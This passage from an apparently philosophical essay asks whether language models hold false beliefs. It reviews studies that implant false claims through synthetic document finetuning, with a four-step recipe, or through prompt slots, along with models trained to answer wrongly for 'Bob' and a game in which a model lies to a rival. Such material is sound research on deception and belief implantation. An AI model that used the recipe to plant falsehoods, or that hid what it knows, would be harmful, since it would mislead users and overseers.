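Two measures show how well the predictions matched the models' outputs. Concordance is the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. R² is the share of the variation in a model's outputs that the predictions account for. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on concordance and between 60% and 90% on R². Less capable models scored much lower. Their outputs also depended on the wording, and they often accepted a bet only at a higher probability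 than they needed for an equivalent decision. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that talking about beliefs helps predict the behavior of highly capable models, but not necessarily that of early ones. However, they ranked the models by a capability index, not age, so their evidence more directly supports a difference between weak and strong models than between early and recent ones.

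The study mainly tests whether a model's outputs are coherent, whether or not they are true, which makes it relevant to systematic error. A model that classified every sick patient as healthy, and made all its decisions accordingly, could score as well as an excellent doctor. If such coherence is a good reason to attribute beliefs to a system, then a system can have beliefs about a subject without being mostly right about it.

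Consistent outputs don't conclusively show that a system has beliefs. A spreadsheet that calculated the risk of kidney disease and compared it with a threshold would give very consistent outputs, but few people would say it believed anything. The strongest models did more than this, because their decisions remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder applied the method to a new kind of question or presented the choice in a new way. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

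They also had two of the models write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which passage preceded the answer. So if we ask the 20 questions about cities in 20 separate conversations, we might be comparing answers that come from slightly different beliefs.

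### Keeping a log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious way to use internal evidence, which he calls propositional interpretability. It aims to explain an AI system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Researchers can already find activity in language models that seems to correspond to particular concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether a system represented "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the attitude, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

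His long-term challenge is "thought logging", a method that would list a system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. For the model that answered our 20 questions insincerely, it might contain the belief that Oslo is north of Rome and the goal of saying otherwise.

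Chalmers draws on two common philosophical principles to decide what an internal state represents. One is based on the information the state carries, meaning what it regularly occurs with, and the other on how the system uses the state. Information alone wouldn't settle our example, because a state that occurs only when a sentence is false carries as much information about whether the sentence is true as a state that occurs only when it is true. How the system uses the two states can distinguish them. In one study Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and found activity that corresponded to a black piece on a certain square. When they changed it to the activity for a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece.

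Chalmers thinks the project may take decades. Researchers usually need to know which sentences are true before they can train a probe, and it isn't obvious how to extend the method from beliefs to goals. If content depends partly on a system's surroundings, as externalism holds, even a complete record of its internal activity may not be enough to determine what its states are about. Chalmers suggests including facts about the surroundings where they are available and otherwise using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" for water. He also allows for attitudes in a broader sense that doesn't require a mind, so even a thermostat could represent the temperature and have the goal of changing it.

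### Whether the answers mean anything

All of this assumes that the model's "no" means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. If they are right, the 20 answers have no meaning and so aren't false.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have a definite meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can all see what it is and naturally take her to be talking about the baseball bat, but most people would say that her statement is false. They conclude that her intention helps to determine what she said.

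A language model, they argue, has nothing that could play this role. It turns text into numbers that don't distinguish the two kinds of bat, and it learns from training only which pieces of text tend to follow others. When we read its output, we pretend that a competent speaker produced it, as we might if an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence. They call the result "ersatz" meaning and accept that we can learn true things by relying on it.

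Their claim about the numbers is too strong. A model starts with the same numbers for "bat" in every sentence, but as Herrmann and Levinstein explain, it then repeatedly adjusts each word's numbers using information from earlier words. Its internal state at the word "bat" will therefore be different after a question about flying mammals than after one about baseball. This removes one reason for thinking that nothing inside the model could distinguish the two meanings, though it doesn't prove that the model has intentions.

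Other philosophers think the model can borrow the meanings of its words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss the case of Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, because she got his name from people who use it to refer to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models get their words from us in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must also intend to use the name as others do, since she could have decided to use it for her pet aardvark instead. This is plausible for Lucy, but it counts against Mandelkern and Linzen only if a model also needs such an intention, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

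Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, deny that meaning requires intentions. "Meaning is a low bar", they write, and a chatbot's sentence can meet it even if the chatbot has no mental states, intentions or rationality. They point out that what people say can also differ from what they have in mind. For example, a passenger who says "turn left" when she means right has still told the driver to turn left.

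This seems the better view of the model's sentences, and it fits the case of the imaginary husband who used "impostor" erratically. His words had their usual English meanings, even though we couldn't attribute a definite belief to him. Similarly, "no" is a false answer in English to "Is Oslo north of Rome?", whether the model has a false belief, has swapped its words or is playing a character. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right and the answer has no meaning, we would still have to explain how the model got all 20 questions wrong.

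## Experiments on language models trained to give false answers

With the 20 wrong answers about cities, we didn't know where the errors had come from. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to repeat a falsehood they chose. They then know which false answer to look for, how the model answered before the training, and what text changed its answers, which is more than any clinician knows about a patient. They still have to work out whether the model now believes the falsehood, has the correct information but doesn't express it, or has no stable belief on the subject.

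### Documents from a false world

A common method is synthetic document finetuning, which means training a language model further on generated documents that presuppose a chosen claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in a model called Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method has four steps:

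1. The researchers describe a world in which the claim is true, including background and reasons for it.
2. Another language model writes 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and revises them.
3. The researchers add 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these, the trained model tends to bring up the claim when people ask about other things.
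4. They train the model to predict all this text.

They chose claims of four kinds, which differ in how strongly the model's earlier training counts against them.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it conflicts with | When challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later than the model's training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. | Nothing the model has read | Usually survives |
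| Earlier than that, but conceivable | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022. | Some news reports | Usually survives |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Technical knowledge | Usually survives |
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance. | Basic science | Often fails |

The variety of the documents mattered a great deal. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description repeated the claim when asked about it directly, but was much less likely to use it elsewhere. This was a little like Mrs T, who could still say that McKinley was assassinated but drew no conclusions from it. Whether the documents attributed the claim to famous institutions or to none made no difference.

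### How deep the false claims went

Slocum and colleagues call a belief deep if the model uses it when reasoning about distantly related topics, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true claims. They tested the model's inferences about baking cakes by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted a baking temperature of 450°F or 350°F, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

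Models trained on documents usually applied the false claim in these tasks, though less often if it was egregious. Models given only a persuasive prompt asserting the claim did so too. A third method, which edits a stored fact directly inside the model, often changed one consequence of the fact and left the others unchanged.

The two successful methods produced different results when the researchers challenged the models. They told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the error in a passage containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning didn't help much either. For example, one model noted that 350°F was common advice but then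 settled on 450°F.

The prompted models therefore seem to have had the correct information without expressing it. The model that recommended 450°F is a good candidate for having a false belief, because the claim affected its code, its estimates and its arguments. But it is hard to say that the model trained on the false law of gravity believed either that law or the true one, because it used the false law to solve physics problems and then identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage.

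Even the cake model resembles a misinformed person more than a patient with a delusion. Someone who had read 40,000 documents that all gave 450°F would have some reason to distrust a stranger who said otherwise. DS had no comparable testimony to support his belief. The model was also right about most other things, including what cakes and ovens are. The experiment therefore shows that a system can have a local false belief, but leaves open whether it could be wrong about nearly everything.

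### False facts supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new round of training for each set of falsehoods. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to respond as if it had already learned any claim placed in a marked slot in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false claims and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents that were each preceded by a prompt containing the relevant claim. They then put new claims in the slot, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas.

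The "belief rate" was the share of answers that acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. An answer that begins "According to the facts provided" doesn't count, because the model could be going along with the claim without believing it. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which made the task easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate reached only about 0.6 after training on 4,000 claims.

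Sutradhar and Roger also tested whether the models would keep asserting a false claim when a user repeatedly objected. The user first asked whether the claim was accurate, then said that reliable sources contradicted it, and finally said they had checked authoritative references and told the model to correct itself. A model passed only if it asserted the claim at the start and again after both objections. The new model did better than the original model with the same claim in its prompt, but worse than models trained on documents about that one claim. In one conversation, it maintained throughout that Netflix was founded in 1998, although the correct year is 1997.

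In a further round of training, the researchers rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning the prompt. It then mentioned the prompt less and gave in less often to the user's objections. But the researchers warn that the model may only have learned not to mention where the claim came from. Similarly, a patient who finds that talking about the impostor keeps him in hospital may stop mentioning the impostor without changing his mind.

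To look for hidden disbelief, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity partway through its processing into words. They counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words were common when the original model processed a false claim, but rare in the trained model, which processed false claims in the slot much as it processed true ones. This counts against the trained model silently rejecting the claims. It doesn't show that the model believed them, because someone can suppose something for the sake of argument without constantly thinking that it is false.

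The evidence supports, at most, a belief that lasts as long as the prompt. The researchers chose a training setting at which the model didn't assert a claim when the slot was absent. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, acted on the claims about 90% of the time, but no more than 20% of the time without citing the prompt. It was mostly following instructions, so the better interpretation of its behavior is that it had correct information it didn't express.

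The researchers also asked the models whether various things were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false claim had lost much of their ability to tell the difference, while the model with the slot kept most of it. Implanting a falsehood can therefore affect a model's answers far beyond the subject of that falsehood, even if the researchers intended to change only one belief.

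### Models that err only for Bob

In an older experiment, reported in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". They trained eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, for a total of 96 "quirky" models.

Bob's mistakes followed rules. When adding numbers, he accepted a sum whose first digit was one too high, so he would say 17 + 25 = 52. He placed a city in the northern hemisphere if it lay east of Greenwich, which put Sydney in the north and New York in the south. He was right about some cities by accident, so nobody could recover the truth by reversing his answers.

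The researchers trained probes on the models' internal activity in Alice's prompts and applied them to the activity in Bob's. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is again chance and 0 means the probe ranked every pair in the wrong order.

On the questions where Alice and Bob disagreed, the probes' outputs mostly matched Alice's answers, even though the model was giving Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful prompts. In a harder test, probes trained only on Alice's easy questions were applied to Bob's hard ones. Using Bob's own labels gave a score of 0.53 on this test, and using correct labels in Alice's prompts gave 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the lower score to the higher.

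These models are the clearest case of a system that has correct information but doesn't express it. A probe trained directly on the correct answers did almost as well in Bob's prompts as in Alice's. But a model can fail to express the truth without being insincere. For example, some of the prompts asked whether Bob thinks that a city is in the northern hemisphere, and "Yes" could be a true report of what Bob thinks even if the city isn't there.

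The probes were also less reliable in the models' later layers, those closest to the output, where they sometimes followed Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues point out that training on Alice's prompts can't determine whether a probe will follow the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because in those prompts the two are the same.

### When a truth probe measures something else

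*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how misleading this ambiguity can be. In the experiment, the prompt tells a model that a secret value is 0 or 1, and the model earns a reward for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could learn to detect either the true value or the answer the game requires, because the two are always the same in those conversations and differ only in conversations with rivals.

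One model, Gemma-2-9B, gave the rival a false answer in every test. The probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 in the final layer, so it put nearly every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored a perfect 1. This shows that the model still represented the true value, and that the first probe had been tracking the answer the model was required to give. The first probe's score alone might have led a researcher to conclude that the model no longer represented the truth, or had come to believe its false answers.

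Jayabahu adds that the second probe had about twice as many training examples, including rival conversations labelled with the truth, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have found a copy of it. He claims only that the information was recoverable, not that the model believed or used it.

The same ambiguity affects the probes that Slocum and colleagues used on implanted claims. They trained the probes on general knowledge, where the model's likely answer is usually true. The probes then classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false. We would expect this if the model believed the claims, but also if the probes were tracking what it was about to say. The probes gave similar results for the prompted models, which often dropped the same claims when challenged.

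In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between false implanted claims and true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 ordinary facts. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each. The probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

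The claims that the probe missed are the best evidence that an implanted falsehood can resemble genuine knowledge in a model's internal representations. They were also the easiest to implant, and the model already found many of the later events plausible before this training. The claims that the probe caught are harder to interpret. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on this difference. If so, it detected that the claims came from unusual text, which doesn't mean that the model disbelieved them.

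Other studies disagree about how far truth probes generalise:

- *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task generally fail on others, at least in three fairly small models.
- *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes cope better with negation in more capable models. They failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The trouble that Herrmann and Levinstein had with sentences containing "not" may therefore be partly a problem with weaker models.
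- *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes which worked across five types of truth still missed lies that flattered the user. Probes trained on all the types together did well on all of them.

A probe that works on new subjects and formats may still be measuring something other than belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes probes that kept most of their accuracy when the researchers moved from plain text to a chat format, but warns that the probes may track coherence or likelihood. For example, "Bad air causes cholera" is false, but it sounds much more like a textbook sentence than "Bad air causes Tuesdays."

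*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) describes cases where a probe contradicts a model's answer. In one example, a model answers that the singer Sting is a police officer, while a probe favours "no". Across several models and datasets, most such disagreements arose when the probe or the model was uncertain. In those cases, the model is usually better described as having no stable belief than as concealing what it knows.

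A probe is most informative when researchers have trained it on cases where the truth and the expected answer differ, and when its output matches the model's behaviour. In the experiments on implanted claims, the main evidence for false belief is how the models used and defended those claims.

### Confident errors and the comparison with patients

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the word "delusion" to errors that nobody implanted. It defines a delusion as a wrong answer that a model gives with unusually high confidence, meaning higher than its average confidence in its correct answers to the same set of questions.

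How many errors count as delusions depends heavily on how the researchers measure confidence. Llama-3.1-8B got 28.8% of one set of general-knowledge questions wrong. When the researchers measured confidence by how consistently the model repeated an answer, 20% of these errors counted as delusions. When they instead asked the model how confident it was after it had answered, 69% did. Errors made with high confidence on every measure are reasonable candidates for false beliefs. Where the measures disagree, it is doubtful that the model has a stable belief.

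The confident errors were harder to correct than the ordinary ones. When the researchers told the same model that it could answer "I don't know", it did so for 4.3% of its confident errors and 18.8% of its ordinary ones. Under their strictest instructions, the figures were 40.3% and 69.7%. They also trained it to reply "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. When such replies made up half of the training examples, the model declined to repeat 72.7% of its confident errors and 91.3% of its ordinary ones. Raising the proportion to 90% nearly closed the gap, but the model then refused to answer 93.4% of all the questions. When asked to reconsider their answers, models also kept their confident errors more often than their ordinary ones.

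Part of this result follows from the definition. Xu and colleagues picked out the errors in which the model was most confident, so it is hardly surprising that the model is less likely to answer "I don't know" about those. People also stick to errors they are confident in, and nobody would call them deluded for that alone. A man at a pub quiz, for example, may be as sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia as he is of his correct answers, and may refuse to change his answer when a teammate hesitates.

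The comparison with patients also fails in more important ways. Nothing in these experiments corresponds to the abnormal experience that probably started DS's delusion. The model also has no earlier life, so Jaspers's question of whether a belief grew out of someone's history or broke into it doesn't arise. Its mistakes seem to come from the same kind of learning as its correct answers. In an experiment with questions about fictional things, Xu and colleagues removed training examples that closely resembled the questions behind the confident errors or had the same answers. Confident errors fell from 0.7% of answers to 0.1%.

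The models' answers also depend on context much more than most delusions do. Changing the instructions made Llama-3.1-8B about nine times as likely to withhold a confident error. Giving it 20 relevant passages to read before it answered cut its confident errors by 65% and its ordinary errors by 68%, so evidence corrected the supposed delusions almost as readily as other mistakes. Some patients, such as LU, also respond to evidence, but evidence made no lasting difference to DS.
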